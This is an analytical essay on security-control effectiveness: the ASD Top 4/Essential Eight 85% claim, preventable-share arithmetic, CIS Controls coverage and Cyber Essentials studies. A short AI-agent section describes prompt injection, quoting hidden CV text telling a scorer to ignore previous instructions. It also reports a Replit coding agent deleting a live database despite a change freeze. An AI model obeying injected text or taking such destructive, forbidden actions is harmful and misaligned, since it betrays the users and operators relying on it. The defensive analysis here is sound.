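# Do a few security controls prevent most intrusions, and does the same hold for AI agents?

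## What does it mean to say that a few controls prevent most intrusions?

A security control is a measure that lowers the chance or the harm of a security incident. For example, patching means installing a software maker's fixes before attackers exploit the flaws. Restricting administrator rights means that staff read email and browse the web from ordinary accounts, so a malicious attachment runs without the permissions needed to change the whole machine. Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password at login, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is much less useful. Security standards list many such measures, and hardly any organisation has the money or staff to implement them all.

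An intrusion is unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. Incidents are a broader category that also includes fraud and accidents. Security agencies, standards bodies and insurers often say that a handful of controls would stop most intrusions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2014), for example, put the figure at 85 per cent or more for four controls used together. The research behind these claims is thin. Staff at CACR, a research centre at Indiana University, wanted a short list of controls for local governments but found only three studies whose methods they trusted, according to the centre's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*.

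### AI agents and how they go wrong

Whether the same holds for AI agents is a newer question. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. For example, a coding agent runs commands on a computer, and a wallet agent signs payments. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, divides the risks that come from the model itself into attacks on the model, backdoors planted in it, and harm from a model that nobody has tampered with.

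The attack that worries security people most is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV, and the model may do so. NIST uses the term "agent hijacking" when such text makes an agent take harmful actions. Database software had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by keeping commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks a complete fix may never arrive and advises limiting what the system can do.

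A no-attacker failure is harm an agent does while pursuing its task, with nobody attacking it. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent had a standing rule against changes, a task that seemed to need one, and the credentials to make it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) calls such events "safety failures", a label it reserves for cases where no adversary supplied the trigger. A filter that searches for injected instructions does not help here, because there are none.

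### Three claims in one slogan

Somebody who says that a few controls prevent most intrusions could mean any of these:

- A few controls cover most of the techniques that attackers use.
- A few controls greatly lower one organisation's risk.
- If every organisation had a few controls, most incidents would not happen.

A claim about techniques rests on a coverage figure, the percentage of listed attack techniques or vulnerabilities that a control addresses on paper. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a meta-review of 18 studies, discusses an example in which Such and colleagues drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of ten thousand and checked them against four imaginary companies. The controls in Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, fully or partly dealt with 98.5 per cent of the 137 vulnerabilities that could have affected those companies. This figure doesn't estimate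 how many attacks the scheme stops, because the exercise assumed prompt patching, which often doesn't happen, and gave every vulnerability equal weight, although attackers only ever exploit about 5 per cent of vulnerabilities. If a control blocks 90 of 100 listed techniques but attackers use the other ten in four out of five intrusions, its coverage is 90 per cent but it can stop at most a fifth of intrusions.

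For one organisation's risk the natural measure is relative risk, which divides the incident rate among organisations without a control by the rate among those with it. A relative risk of 2 means that organisations without the control suffer incidents at twice the rate. (The insurance broker Marsh publishes this ratio under the name "signal strength".)

The last claim, about all incidents, depends on another number, the preventable share. This is the share of all incidents that would not happen if everyone had the control, assuming that the control is what prevents them. Epidemiologists call it the population attributable fraction. *Population attributable fraction* (Mansournia and Altman, 2018) defines it as (O − E)/O, where O is the number of cases observed and E is the number expected if nobody had the harmful exposure. For a security control, the exposure is not having it. The paper's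 example is smoking in England and Wales around 1950, when 11,189 lung cancer deaths were observed and 1,875 would have been expected without smoking, so smoking accounted for 83 per cent of the deaths.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms lack some control, and 20 of those 200 suffer a breach, a rate of 10 per cent. Of the 800 firms that have the control, 40 suffer a breach, a rate of 5 per cent, so the relative risk is 2. If the 200 firms had the control too, and their rate fell to 5 per cent, they would suffer 10 breaches instead of 20. The total would drop from 60 to 50, so the preventable share is 10 out of 60, or 17 per cent.

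The general formula follows from the same steps. Write q for the share of organisations lacking the control, R for the relative risk and r for the breach rate among those that have it. The overall rate is (1 − q)r + qRr, which equals r(1 + q(R − 1)). With the control everywhere the rate would be r. Subtract, divide by the overall rate, and r cancels:

preventable share = q(R − 1) / (1 + q(R − 1))

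With q = 0.2 and R = 2 this gives 0.2/1.2, the same 17 per cent. Other values give quite different answers:

| Relative risk | 5% lack the control | 20% lack it | 50% lack it | Nobody has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 17% | 44% | 67% | 80% |
| 10 | 31% | 64% | 82% | 90% |

A single control can prevent most incidents only if q(R − 1) exceeds 1, where q is the share of organisations without the control and R is their risk relative to organisations that have it. A control that halves risk can't meet this condition even if no organisation has it yet. One that cuts risk to a fifth can, but only if more than a quarter of organisations still lack it. As more organisations adopt a control, the share of incidents it could still prevent shrinks, though it protects each of them as well as before. A control can therefore be indispensable to an individual firm even when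 wider adoption would do little to reduce the national total.

More than one control can be enough to prevent the same breach. If an intruder needs both a stolen password and an account with too many rights, blocking either would end the attack. Suppose that control A alone would have prevented 40 of the 60 breaches and control B alone 35, with 25 of them on both lists. The separate shares add up to 125 per cent, but together the controls prevent 50 breaches. B's marginal contribution, meaning what it adds once A is in place, is only 10. Levine (2007), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that shares worked out one factor at a time will usually total more than 100 per cent. So the five controls that rank highest individually may not be the best five to have together.

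Levine also warns that broad definitions inflate the share. If you treat being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer, you can report a share of 100 per cent without learning anything. "Poor basic hygiene" has much the same problem, because almost any firm that suffers a breach will have fallen short somewhere. Levine asks which real intervention would produce the promised drop. An order to buy a product may not result in every firm having the control. If only half of the 200 firms in the example adopted it, that would prevent 5 of the 60 breaches.

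### Confounding, and attackers who switch

The arithmetic so far assumes that the control caused the difference between the two groups of firms. Some or all of the difference could come from confounding, where a third factor, such as size or good management, affects both which controls an organisation has and how often it is breached. If the 200 firms without the control are also the ones without competent IT staff, giving them the control might only reduce their breaches from 20 to 18. The preventable share would then be 3 per cent, even though the relative risk in the data would still be 2.

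*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that among victims of ransomware (malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays), 69 per cent of organisations with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, against 81 per cent of those without. Multi-factor authentication does not restore locked files, so the likely explanation is that well-run organisations have both this control and a way to recover their data. Such confounding can also make a good control look useless. Financial firms invest in the best controls and still suffer many attacks, because attackers target them more.

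Records of AI agent incidents have the same problem. In one part of the registry that Kumar and colleagues compiled, 8 per cent of records about simple assistants involved real harm, compared with 54 per cent for fully autonomous agents. This difference mostly reflects how each event came to light, so it doesn't show that taking away autonomy is a powerful control. Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, which rarely hurt anyone, made up 76 of the 83 assistant records but only 26 of the 59 fully autonomous ones.

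Even a causal association can mislead, because attackers, unlike lung cancer, adapt. Suppose a criminal group can break into 60 firms a year and prefers easy targets. Firms without the control are then broken into at twice the rate of the others, as in the example, and each firm benefits from adopting it. But if all 1,000 firms adopt it, the group still breaks into 60, so the preventable share is zero even though the relative risk was real.

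Actual attackers fall somewhere between that extreme and never switching. Microsoft announced in October 2021 and February 2022 that Office would by default block macros, the small programs inside documents that criminals used to install malware. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that, in email attacks up to June 2022, the use of macro attachments fell by about 66 per cent, while campaigns with container files (archives that hold other files) and Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175 per cent. The block relied on a marker that Windows attaches to files from the internet, and documents inside containers did not carry it. These figures count attempts, so they don't show whether successful intrusions fell overall. Switching also takes effort, and criminologists who study physical security measures have often found that crime does not simply move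 elsewhere.

Attackers' targets are still changing. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 90 zero-days in 2025, meaning flaws used before the maker had a fix. ITPro's *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year* adds that 43 of them were in business products, a record, while attacks through browsers fell to a historical low. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that exploitation begins, on average, seven days before a patch exists. Fast patching cannot prevent attacks that come before the patch. That average is consistent with attackers first exploiting many other flaws months after the fix, so patching is still worth doing, but a link between fast patching and few breaches in data from 2020 may be weaker now.

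### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

**Expert judgement** is the weakest kind of evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate ranked 35 measures from "essential" down to "average" based on its experience responding to intrusions and testing government systems. Responders know a lot about intrusions, but they seldom see the attacks that failed, and outsiders can't check the ranking.

**Mapping on paper** is easier to check because anyone can redo it. The Cyber Essentials study is an example. Mapping yields a coverage figure and can rule out a control, because a control that addresses none of the known techniques is unlikely to help. It doesn't account for how often attackers use each technique or how well real firms run the control.

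**Association** studies compare real organisations with and without a control, facing real attackers. Most of the studies in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* are of this type, and they report relative risks or similar measures. Their main weakness is confounding, because statistical adjustment removes only the effects of factors somebody measured. The meta-review makes a fair case that an association is a reliable guide when there is also a technical reason to expect the effect, though I think much of the support has to come from the technical reason.

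A **before-and-after comparison** tracks the same organisations, or the same kind of attack, before and after a control is introduced. This removes the effect of stable differences between firms, but not the effect of other changes in the same months. In Proofpoint's data, for example, the use of one type of macro jumped in March 2022 despite a downward trend, probably because a single group was running more campaigns and sending more email.

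**Experiments** give the strongest evidence. The researcher decides who gets the control, ideally at random, so that nothing else differs systematically between the groups. None of the 18 studies in the meta-review was a randomised trial, because few companies would let a researcher leave them unpatched at random. This obstacle largely disappears with AI agents, because a researcher can run the same agent on the same task as often as the budget allows. Wang and colleagues recreated the Replit deletion with a set of software tests that used the live database, and compared it with runs that differed only in that the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the live database, while the records survived in all 15 comparison runs.

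That is good evidence that a separate test database prevents this accident. It doesn't give a preventable share, because the formula needs q, and the experiment can't measure how many companies let their agents' tests touch live data.

Lists of incidents can't fill the gap because they leave out the cases where nothing went wrong. If only the 60 breaches among the 1,000 firms in the earlier example were public, a reader would see that 40 of the victims had the control and might conclude that it doesn't work, when in fact it halves the risk. Seeing that requires data on the other 940 firms. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own 487 records, which include no count of the agents that ran without trouble. Controls that work seldom make the news, and for 390 of the records the sources give no information on how any control performed.

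## Where does the Australian figure of 85 per cent come from?

The figure was originally 70 per cent. The Australian Signals Directorate is an intelligence agency that also helps to defend government networks. In February 2010, when it was called the Defence Signals Directorate, it published a ranked list of 35 strategies against targeted intrusions. In a targeted intrusion, an adversary picks a victim for the information it holds, often starting with a malicious email. The agency wrote that the first four strategies could have prevented at least 70 per cent of the targeted intrusions it responded to in 2009.

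The four, soon known as the Top 4, were patching applications, patching operating systems, limiting administrator accounts, and application whitelisting, which lets a computer run only approved programs (the agency now calls it application control). Later editions of the paper changed both the number and the wording:

| Edition | Share | What the agency counted |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | at least 70% | intrusions it responded to in 2009 that the four could have prevented |
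| July 2011 | at least 85% | intrusions it responded to in 2010 that the four would have prevented |
| October 2012 | at least 85% | intrusions it responded to in 2011 that used "unsophisticated techniques" the four would have mitigated |
| February 2014 | at least 85% | the same, for intrusions it "responds to", with no year |

The Australian Signals Directorate counted intrusions, and only those it had responded to itself. Its 2012 edition worded the claim more carefully, limiting it to unsophisticated techniques and replacing "prevented" with the weaker "mitigated". For example, restricting administrator rights mainly stops an intruder who is already inside from spreading, so a mitigated intrusion may still have happened.

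The jump from 70 to 85 per cent is odd. In the 2011 edition, the Australian Signals Directorate wrote that the effectiveness of the four controls "remains unchanged", and in the next sentence gave 70 per cent for 2009 and 85 per cent for 2010. The paper doesn't explain the increase. Attackers may have changed their methods between those years, or analysts may have judged the cases differently.

Odder still, the figure then stopped changing. The Top 4 became mandatory for government agencies in April 2013, according to *Unlocking the Essential Eight*, a guide from the Australian security consultancy CyberCX. Wider adoption should have lowered the figure. If the four controls together cut an organisation's risk by 85 per cent, they could prevent 85 per cent of intrusions when no organisation has them. Once half of organisations have them, they could prevent only 74 per cent of the intrusions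 that still occur, and once four in five do, 53 per cent. Yet ten months after the mandate, the Australian Signals Directorate was still writing "at least 85%". Either hardly any agency had all four controls working by then, or nobody had recalculated the number.

### From four controls to eight

In 2017 the agency widened the list to cover ransomware, malicious insiders and other threats, and named eight strategies as the baseline for every organisation. These are the Essential Eight:

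- patch applications
- patch operating systems
- use multi-factor authentication
- restrict administrative privileges
- control which applications can run
- restrict Microsoft Office macros
- harden user applications, for example by blocking web advertisements and Java in browsers
- keep regular backups

That revision, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Strategies to mitigate cyber security incidents*, dropped the percentage. It describes the eight strategies as "so effective" against targeted intrusions and ransomware that they form a new baseline, but gives no figure for their effectiveness. The agency also removed the column that ranked the strategies from 1 to 35 because some readers were misinterpreting it.

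### How the wording drifted

Other people repeated the number but changed what it measured, starting when it was still 70 per cent. iTnews' *Defence cyber security chief pushes intrusion prevention* opens by crediting the result to "simple patching or administrative rights". This omits whitelisting and makes it sound as if either of two controls would be enough, when the figure was for a package of four.

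By 2017, news reports had also changed the unit from intrusions to techniques. *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies*, in iTnews, reports that the controls mitigate over 85 per cent of the *techniques* used in targeted intrusions, and the news site OpenGov Asia also counts techniques. Both attribute this to the agency, which may have put it that way somewhere, but all four editions of its paper count intrusions. A share of techniques measures only how many techniques the controls cover, not how many intrusions they prevent. The confusion may have started with the phrase "unsophisticated techniques" in the 2012 edition.

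Companies that sell security products and services went further. Macquarie Government's *'Essential 8' strategies to mitigate cyber security incidents* (2017) dropped the restriction to cases the agency had responded to and referred to "over 85% of unauthorised intrusions". Check Point's *ASD Top 35 Mitigation Strategies* says the Top 4 decrease intrusions by 84 per cent. *NewsBites Drilldown for the Week Ending 26 June 2020* (2020), from the security training organisation SANS, says the agency tested the four controls and found that they mitigated 85 per cent of the "advanced targeted attacks" it was seeing. The agency had written "unsophisticated", and its papers describe no such test. The software company Ivanti now offers to "reduce cyber security risks by 85%" for those who adopt all eight.

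The smallest problem with that last version is the step from "prevents 85 per cent of intrusions" to "cuts your risk by 85 per cent". The share of intrusions a control would prevent equals the fall in risk for an organisation that adopts it when nobody has the control yet, and is smaller when some organisations already do. So if the Top 4 really would have prevented 85 per cent of some class of intrusions, they would lower the risk of that class by at least 85 per cent for an organisation without them. But the class here is targeted intrusions into Australian government networks around 2010. A small business worries more about invoice fraud and ransomware, which the agency's cases don't cover. The agency also never estimated a figure for the eight together, and one of the eight, backups, helps an organisation recover from intrusions but doesn't prevent them.

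### How looking back produces a number

The agency's papers don't explain how the percentage was calculated, but the wording implies that analysts take a finished case, reconstruct the intruder's steps and ask whether any of the controls would have stopped the intrusion.

This invented case uses steps that the Australian Signals Directorate describes in the detailed companion to its 2014 list. An official opens a PDF attached to a convincing email. The file exploits a known flaw in an old PDF reader and installs malware. The intruder moves to other computers with stolen account details, packs documents into an archive and sends it out. A patched reader would have made the file harmless, and whitelisting would have kept the malware from running. Limiting administrator rights might have slowed the spread. The analysts would count this as an intrusion that the Top 4 would have stopped.

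The package counts as a success if any one of its four controls would have worked, so it can score well even if each control is mediocre. If each would have stopped only 40 per cent of cases, independently of the others, at least one would have worked in 1 − 0.6⁴ of cases, or 87 per cent. Real controls overlap, so each would have to stop more than 40 per cent to reach that total. Still, the 85 per cent figure is little help in judging any single control, or whether three of them would have done almost as well.

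The method also assumes that the control would have been fully in place and working. The agency wanted serious flaws patched within two days, which is difficult for a large department. It acknowledged that the strength of whitelisting depends on the product, its settings and the file permissions. It called the Top 4 the "sweet spot" of a large gain for a relatively small investment, but in its 2014 table it rated the upfront cost of both whitelisting and application patching as high.

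Another assumption is that a blocked intruder goes away. The companion paper gives reason to doubt this. It warns that if responders clean up before they understand an intrusion, the same adversaries will break into more machines with different malware. A foreign service that wants one ministry's documents can't settle for an easier victim, so it has strong reason to look for another way in.

Judgements of this kind also go out of date. The agency ranked multi-factor authentication 16th in 2011, 6th in 2012 and 11th in 2014, then made it one of the essential eight in 2017, citing the prevalence of stolen passwords and the abuse of remote access. User education fell from 8th to 20th to 28th. The agency explained the last drop by an increase in intrusions that an educated user wouldn't notice. Some of this movement must reflect changes in what attackers do, but an outsider can't tell how much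 came from analysts changing their minds.

### What the agency knew and what it left out

The agency published no cases, and no edition gives the number of intrusions behind the percentage. A leaflet for managers, Australian Signals Directorate's *Top four mitigation strategies to protect your ICT system* (2012), mentions "thousands" of intrusions since early 2010, so chance alone probably didn't move the figure much. More importantly, the papers don't give the number of organisations that had the four controls, or how many of those suffered an intrusion anyway. Without those numbers, the relative risk can't be calculated. The other 15 per cent could be intrusions into organisations that had all four controls, or into organisations that had none and faced an unusually skilled adversary. The papers don't separate these cases, which would have very different implications.

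Some intrusions do get past a control. CyberCX reports that 75 per cent of the business email compromises it handled in 2024 involved session hijacking, up from 38.5 per cent the year before. In a business email compromise, criminals misuse a work email account, typically to divert payments. Session hijacking lets them take over a login that the user has already completed, which bypasses multi-factor authentication. Someone reviewing older cases, in which a stolen password was enough, would have credited multi-factor authentication with stopping attacks that criminals now carry out by hijacking sessions.

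The Top 4 were sensible advice for a department wondering where to start in 2011. The agency's staff responded to intrusions by foreign adversaries that no academic or insurer could have examined, and tested the networks those adversaries were attacking. The controls it chose block steps that intruders demonstrably used. It said from the start that no single strategy was enough, and it dropped the percentage itself. In the 2017 revision, it wrote that it had seen its guidance mitigate attempts by adversaries working for a foreign intelligence service. OpenGov Asia reports that the agency encouraged any organisation compromised despite properly implementing the strategies to get in touch. Reports of such compromises are the evidence that the 85 per cent lacks. The case for the number is much weaker than the case for the controls, because the number depends on unpublished judgements about what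 would have happened if the controls had been in place.

### How many government bodies have the eight?

Since June 2017 the Australian Signals Directorate has published a maturity model, which grades an organisation from Level 0 to Level 3 on each strategy. The organisation's overall level is its lowest on any strategy. Higher levels are meant to stop more skilled attackers. The agency's *Mapping between the Essential Eight maturity model and the ISM* lists the requirements. At Level 1, for instance, staff need multi-factor authentication for online services that hold sensitive data. At Level 2 they also need it to log in to the organisation's own systems, and it must be a type that resists phishing.

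Since July 2022, non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include the federal departments, have had to reach Level 2 on all eight strategies, but most government bodies haven't. The Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), a report to parliament, found that 22 per cent of entities were at Level 2 or higher, compared with 15 per cent in 2024 and 25 per cent in 2023. The entities counted include corporate entities and government companies, which don't have to meet the requirement. Entities most often reached that level for restricting macros (81 per cent) and least often for multi-factor authentication (34 per cent). Among the original Top 4, the shares ranged from 46 per cent for restricting administrator privileges to 62 per cent for patching operating systems.

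These numbers come mainly from a survey in which entities describe their own progress, and the agency carried out only seven full maturity assessments of its own that year. The numbers fell after 2023 mostly because the agency tightened the requirements for Level 2 in November of that year, so some entities dropped a level without becoming any less secure.

The posture report does not break incidents down by maturity level. The agency responded to 408 incidents reported by government entities in 2024–25, against 406 the year before. These totals do not show that seven more points of compliance made no difference, because only 35 per cent of entities said they had reported at least half of their incidents to the agency. The report supplies q in the formula for the preventable share, since 78 per cent of entities were below Level 2, but not R, the relative risk.

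The agency could probably estimate R, because it holds both the survey answers and the incident reports. It withholds individual entities' results to avoid pointing attackers to the weak ones, but separate averages for entities above and below Level 2 wouldn't identify any of them. Comparing those averages could still mislead, since well-run entities may detect and report more of their incidents. The 223 times the agency notified entities of possible malicious activity might be a better basis for comparison if its monitoring covers both groups about equally, because those notifications don't depend on victims reporting incidents.

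### The replacement of 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) plans to retire the Essential Eight, as iTnews reported in June 2026 in *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. *Australia replaces Essential Eight with new Essentials* (Tarre, 2026) cites growing concern that the old framework no longer reflects the technology organisations use, such as cloud services. On 15 October the agency launched the successor, with separate chapters for enterprise IT, operational technology (the systems that run physical equipment) and organisations working entirely in the cloud. Both frameworks will remain available during the transition, and existing regulatory obligations continue until regulators change them.

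Under the new framework, organisations will report their security area by area instead of by maturity level, according to iTnews' *ASD's Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*. Lisay (2026) reports in *Essential Eight maturity ratings will not carry over* that existing ratings will not convert to the new scoring. Any comparison of maturity with incidents over several years will therefore have to use the old ratings. The launch announcement, the Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Essentials*, describes the new measures as "practical, threat-informed and prioritised" but doesn't give the percentage of intrusions they would prevent.

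## What do the CIS Controls percentages measure?

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American nonprofit, has a longer list than the Australian agency's and has explained how it calculates its percentages. The CIS Critical Security Controls consist of 18 controls, each covering a broad topic such as data recovery or security awareness training. The controls contain 153 specific measures, which CIS calls safeguards.

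CIS sorted the safeguards into three groups by cost and difficulty. The cheapest and easiest group, Implementation Group 1 (IG1), contains 56 safeguards, according to *What are the CIS Critical Security Controls*, a guide from the security company Expel. CIS calls this group "essential cyber hygiene" and thinks every organisation should implement it. The other two groups are for organisations that face more skilled attackers or hold more sensitive data.

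CIS (2021) reported two results from version 2.0 of its Community Defense Model. The full set of CIS Controls defends against about 86 per cent of the techniques in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and IG1 alone gives a high level of protection against the five main types of attack.

### How CIS gets from breach reports to a percentage

The catalogue is called ATT&CK and belongs to MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation. It groups attackers' methods by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at a given stage of an attack, such as getting in or stealing passwords. Each tactic has several techniques, and many techniques have sub-techniques. For example, phishing is a technique for getting in, and emailing a malicious attachment is one of its sub-techniques. MITRE also suggests general mitigations for many techniques.

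CIS built its model on this catalogue in four steps:

1. Choose the attack types. From the telecoms company Verizon's 2020 report on data breaches and other threat reports, CIS picked malware, ransomware, web application hacking, insider privilege and misuse, and targeted intrusions.
2. For each type, list the techniques and sub-techniques that attackers use to carry it out. CIS calls this list an attack pattern.
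3. Go through MITRE's mitigations for each technique and record which safeguards help against it.
4. Count the techniques that have a safeguard against them, and divide by the number on the list.

If the ransomware list had 50 techniques and IG1 contained something useful against 39 of them, the score would be 78 per cent.

That is the ransomware score for IG1. IG1 also scores 77 per cent for malware, 83 per cent for targeted intrusions, and 86 per cent each for web application hacking and insider misuse. For the five types combined, CIS gives 77 per cent for IG1 and 91 per cent for all 153 safeguards. Across the whole catalogue, regardless of attack type, IG1 scores 74 per cent and the full set of safeguards scores 86 per cent. A perfect score isn't possible because some techniques have no known mitigation, as Tripwire, a security software company, notes in a guest post on the model. For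 example, an intruder who lists the files on a computer is using an ordinary function of the operating system.

CIS counts a technique as defended against if a safeguard has "any value against the step", as it said in an interview for Tripwire's *Behind the Community Defense Model with the Center for Internet Security (CIS)*. It also counts techniques that a safeguard can only detect. Detection helps if somebody sees the alert and acts before the attacker finishes, but the model doesn't account for whether that happens.

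The scores are also sensitive to how CIS does the counting. CIS (2020) had published a first version of the model a year earlier, and some of the numbers moved a long way between the two:

| Techniques counted | Safeguards | Version 1.0 (2020) | Version 2.0 (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole catalogue | All | 83% | 86% |
| Whole catalogue | IG1 | 62% | 74% |
| Ransomware | All | 90% | 92% |
| Malware | IG1 | 79% | 77% |
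| Insider misuse | IG1 | 100% | 86% |

For targeted intrusions, the full set of safeguards scored 80 per cent in 2020, and a year later the basic safeguards (IG1) alone scored 83 per cent. Between the two versions, CIS started counting sub-techniques, became stricter about which techniques a safeguard addresses, and moved to newer editions of both the catalogue and the Controls. The 14-point fall in IG1's score for insider misuse over the same year therefore doesn't mean that organisations with those safeguards became that much more exposed to their own staff.

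### Does IG1 show that a few measures do most of the work?

CIS takes the results as strong support for a relatively small number of "well-chosen" steps. IG1 contains 37 per cent of the safeguards but provides 85 per cent of the full set's coverage of the five attack types (77 out of 91), so the coverage does look concentrated.

Overlap between safeguards could produce the same result, though. CIS's *Introducing the Community Defense Model* notes that many techniques have more than one mitigation. Suppose four of the 153 safeguards mitigate each technique that the full set covers. A random set of 56 safeguards would have an 84 per cent chance of including at least one of those four, so it would cover about 84 per cent of what the full set covers, nearly the same as IG1. With two safeguards per technique, a random set would cover 60 per cent, and IG1 would look much better chosen.

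The actual number of safeguards per technique varies. CIS (2024) published the mapping between safeguards and techniques, so anyone could compare IG1 with a few thousand random sets of 56 safeguards. Without that comparison, the 85 per cent figure is weak evidence that CIS picked the right 56, especially since it chose them for low cost and ease rather than coverage.

CIS's other main finding is that safeguard 4.1, "Establish and Maintain a Secure Configuration Process", is the most effective single safeguard against the five attack types. CIS calls it a "linchpin" for all five. It involves setting up computers and software safely, for example by changing default passwords and switching off unneeded services, and keeping them that way.

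It's sensible advice, but the ranking depends on where CIS drew the lines between safeguards, because ranking by coverage favours those with the broadest descriptions. Safeguard 4.1 is a whole process that can involve hundreds of separate settings. If CIS had split it into ten safeguards, each would have covered fewer techniques, and something else might have come top. CIS also has an interest in this result, because it publishes the CIS Benchmarks, which are guides to secure configuration, and cites the finding in support of them.

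### Why coverage is not a share of intrusions

CIS uses evidence about what attackers do to choose the attack types and list the techniques for each. It then counts every technique equally, so the 22 per cent of ransomware techniques that IG1 doesn't cover could be used in very few ransomware attacks or in most of them.

Like the Australian figure, the model assumes that organisations implement every safeguard fully. CIS stated this condition for the 2020 version, writing that "properly implementing" IG1 would defend against all the insider techniques. The studies of real organisations in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* suggest that how a firm runs a control matters more than whether it has the control.

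A coverage figure can also overstate or understate protection because attackers choose their techniques and an attack is a sequence of steps. Suppose a ransomware attack has five steps: the criminal gets in, gains administrator rights, spreads to other computers, deletes the backups and encrypts the files. Suppose also that the catalogue has five techniques for each step, 25 in all, and that the criminal needs one working technique per step.

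A firm that blocks all five ways of gaining administrator rights, and nothing else, has coverage of 5 out of 25, or 20 per cent, but the attack always fails at that step. A firm that blocks four of the five techniques at every step has coverage of 20 out of 25, or 80 per cent, but a criminal who knows all the techniques will get through every time by using the one still open at each step.

Not every criminal knows all the techniques. Say a criminal knows *m* of the five techniques for each step, picked at random. The chance of knowing the open one is *m*/5 at each step, so the chance of completing all five steps is (*m*/5)⁵. For the firm with 80 per cent coverage, this gives:

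| Techniques the criminal knows per step | Attacks that fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% |
| 2 | 99% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 0% |

The firm's coverage is 80 per cent in every row, but it could stop almost every attack or none, depending on the attackers. The lower rows are probably more realistic for professional criminals than random picking, because professionals tend to learn which techniques still work.

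CIS focused on the early stages of an attack when it calculated the 62 per cent for IG1 in its 2020 model, reasoning that stopping an intruder there prevents the later harm. That is right if the safeguards close off every route through an early stage, but we can't tell whether they do from a percentage of techniques.

### How people quote the figures

CIS's wording makes it easy to mistake a coverage figure for a success rate. In its 2021 announcement, CIS called the Controls "highly effective" against the top five attack types and gave the 86 per cent figure in the same sentence. The guest post for Tripwire gave IG1 a "protection level" of 77 to 86 per cent, which sounds like the chance of getting through an attack unharmed.

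*Cyber-Attack Defense*, Jarose's article for CIS, gave figures of 67 per cent for malware and 74 per cent for ransomware under a heading about the "effectiveness" of the CIS Benchmark for Windows 10 against common attacks. These are percentages of the Benchmark's recommendations that relate to at least one technique used in that type of attack, not percentages of techniques that the Benchmark covers. A guide with a single recommendation that helped against a single malware technique would therefore score 100 per cent for malware. Jarose claimed only that a linked recommendation "potentially mitigates, or disrupts" the technique.

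The figures are also getting old. Version 2.0 of the model used version 8.2 of MITRE's catalogue. According to Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study site, the catalogue has now reached version 20.0, with 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, and the additions include prompt injection. In the announcement for its June webinar, *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026), CIS promised version 3.0 of the model before the end of the year. The new version will show at what point in an attack each safeguard acts, which addresses part of the problem in the five-step example. A month after the webinar, Expel's guide still quoted the 77 and 91 per cent figures from 2021.

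Mapping controls to attack techniques is useful for finding gaps. MITRE's *Cloud Security Built with ATT&CK* (January 2026) linked a list of cloud security controls to the catalogue, so that organisations can see which techniques a control is meant to address and then test whether it does. A mapping can show that your 56 safeguards include nothing against a technique criminals are using this month, and you don't need a percentage to see that.

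### Two studies of Cyber Essentials

Researchers have evaluated Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme, in similar ways. It requires five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and prompt security updates. Firms need the certificate to bid for some government contracts.

In the study by Such and colleagues described earlier, the five controls fully or partly dealt with 135 (98.5 per cent) of the 137 vulnerabilities that could have affected the four hypothetical firms. The researchers drew their sample of 200 at random from MITRE's public list of known software flaws for 2013 and 2014, so they couldn't favour flaws that suited the scheme. Random sampling also let them find that the scheme falls short on flaws that a manufacturer has built into a product's design.

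The 98.5 per cent is based on fewer relevant cases than it seems. If attackers exploit about 5 per cent of the 137 vulnerabilities in the sample, as they do of vulnerabilities in general, only about seven mattered in practice. Two of the 137 got past the controls. The score on those that mattered would be five out of seven, or 71 per cent, if both were among them, and 100 per cent if neither was.

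A sample of software flaws also makes patching look more effective than it is. Updates helped against 87.5 per cent of the vulnerabilities, which isn't surprising, because updates fix software flaws. The sample leaves out attacks that don't need a software flaw, such as tricking an employee into typing a password into a fake login page.

*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests the scheme against real attacks, using reports on 50 breaches from a company that runs security for other organisations. Of these, 45 had enough detail to use. Most began with phishing or an exploited vulnerability, and nine involved ransomware.

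The researchers drew each breach as a tree of events leading up to the damage. An AND gate joins events that the attacker needed together, so blocking any one of them is enough, while an OR gate joins events that would each have been sufficient, so the defender has to block them all. A plain count of techniques loses this structure. One researcher drew the tree, another reviewed it, and a third settled disagreements. They then marked where a control could have blocked a branch, using the five Cyber Essentials controls and others from the incident reports and the literature.

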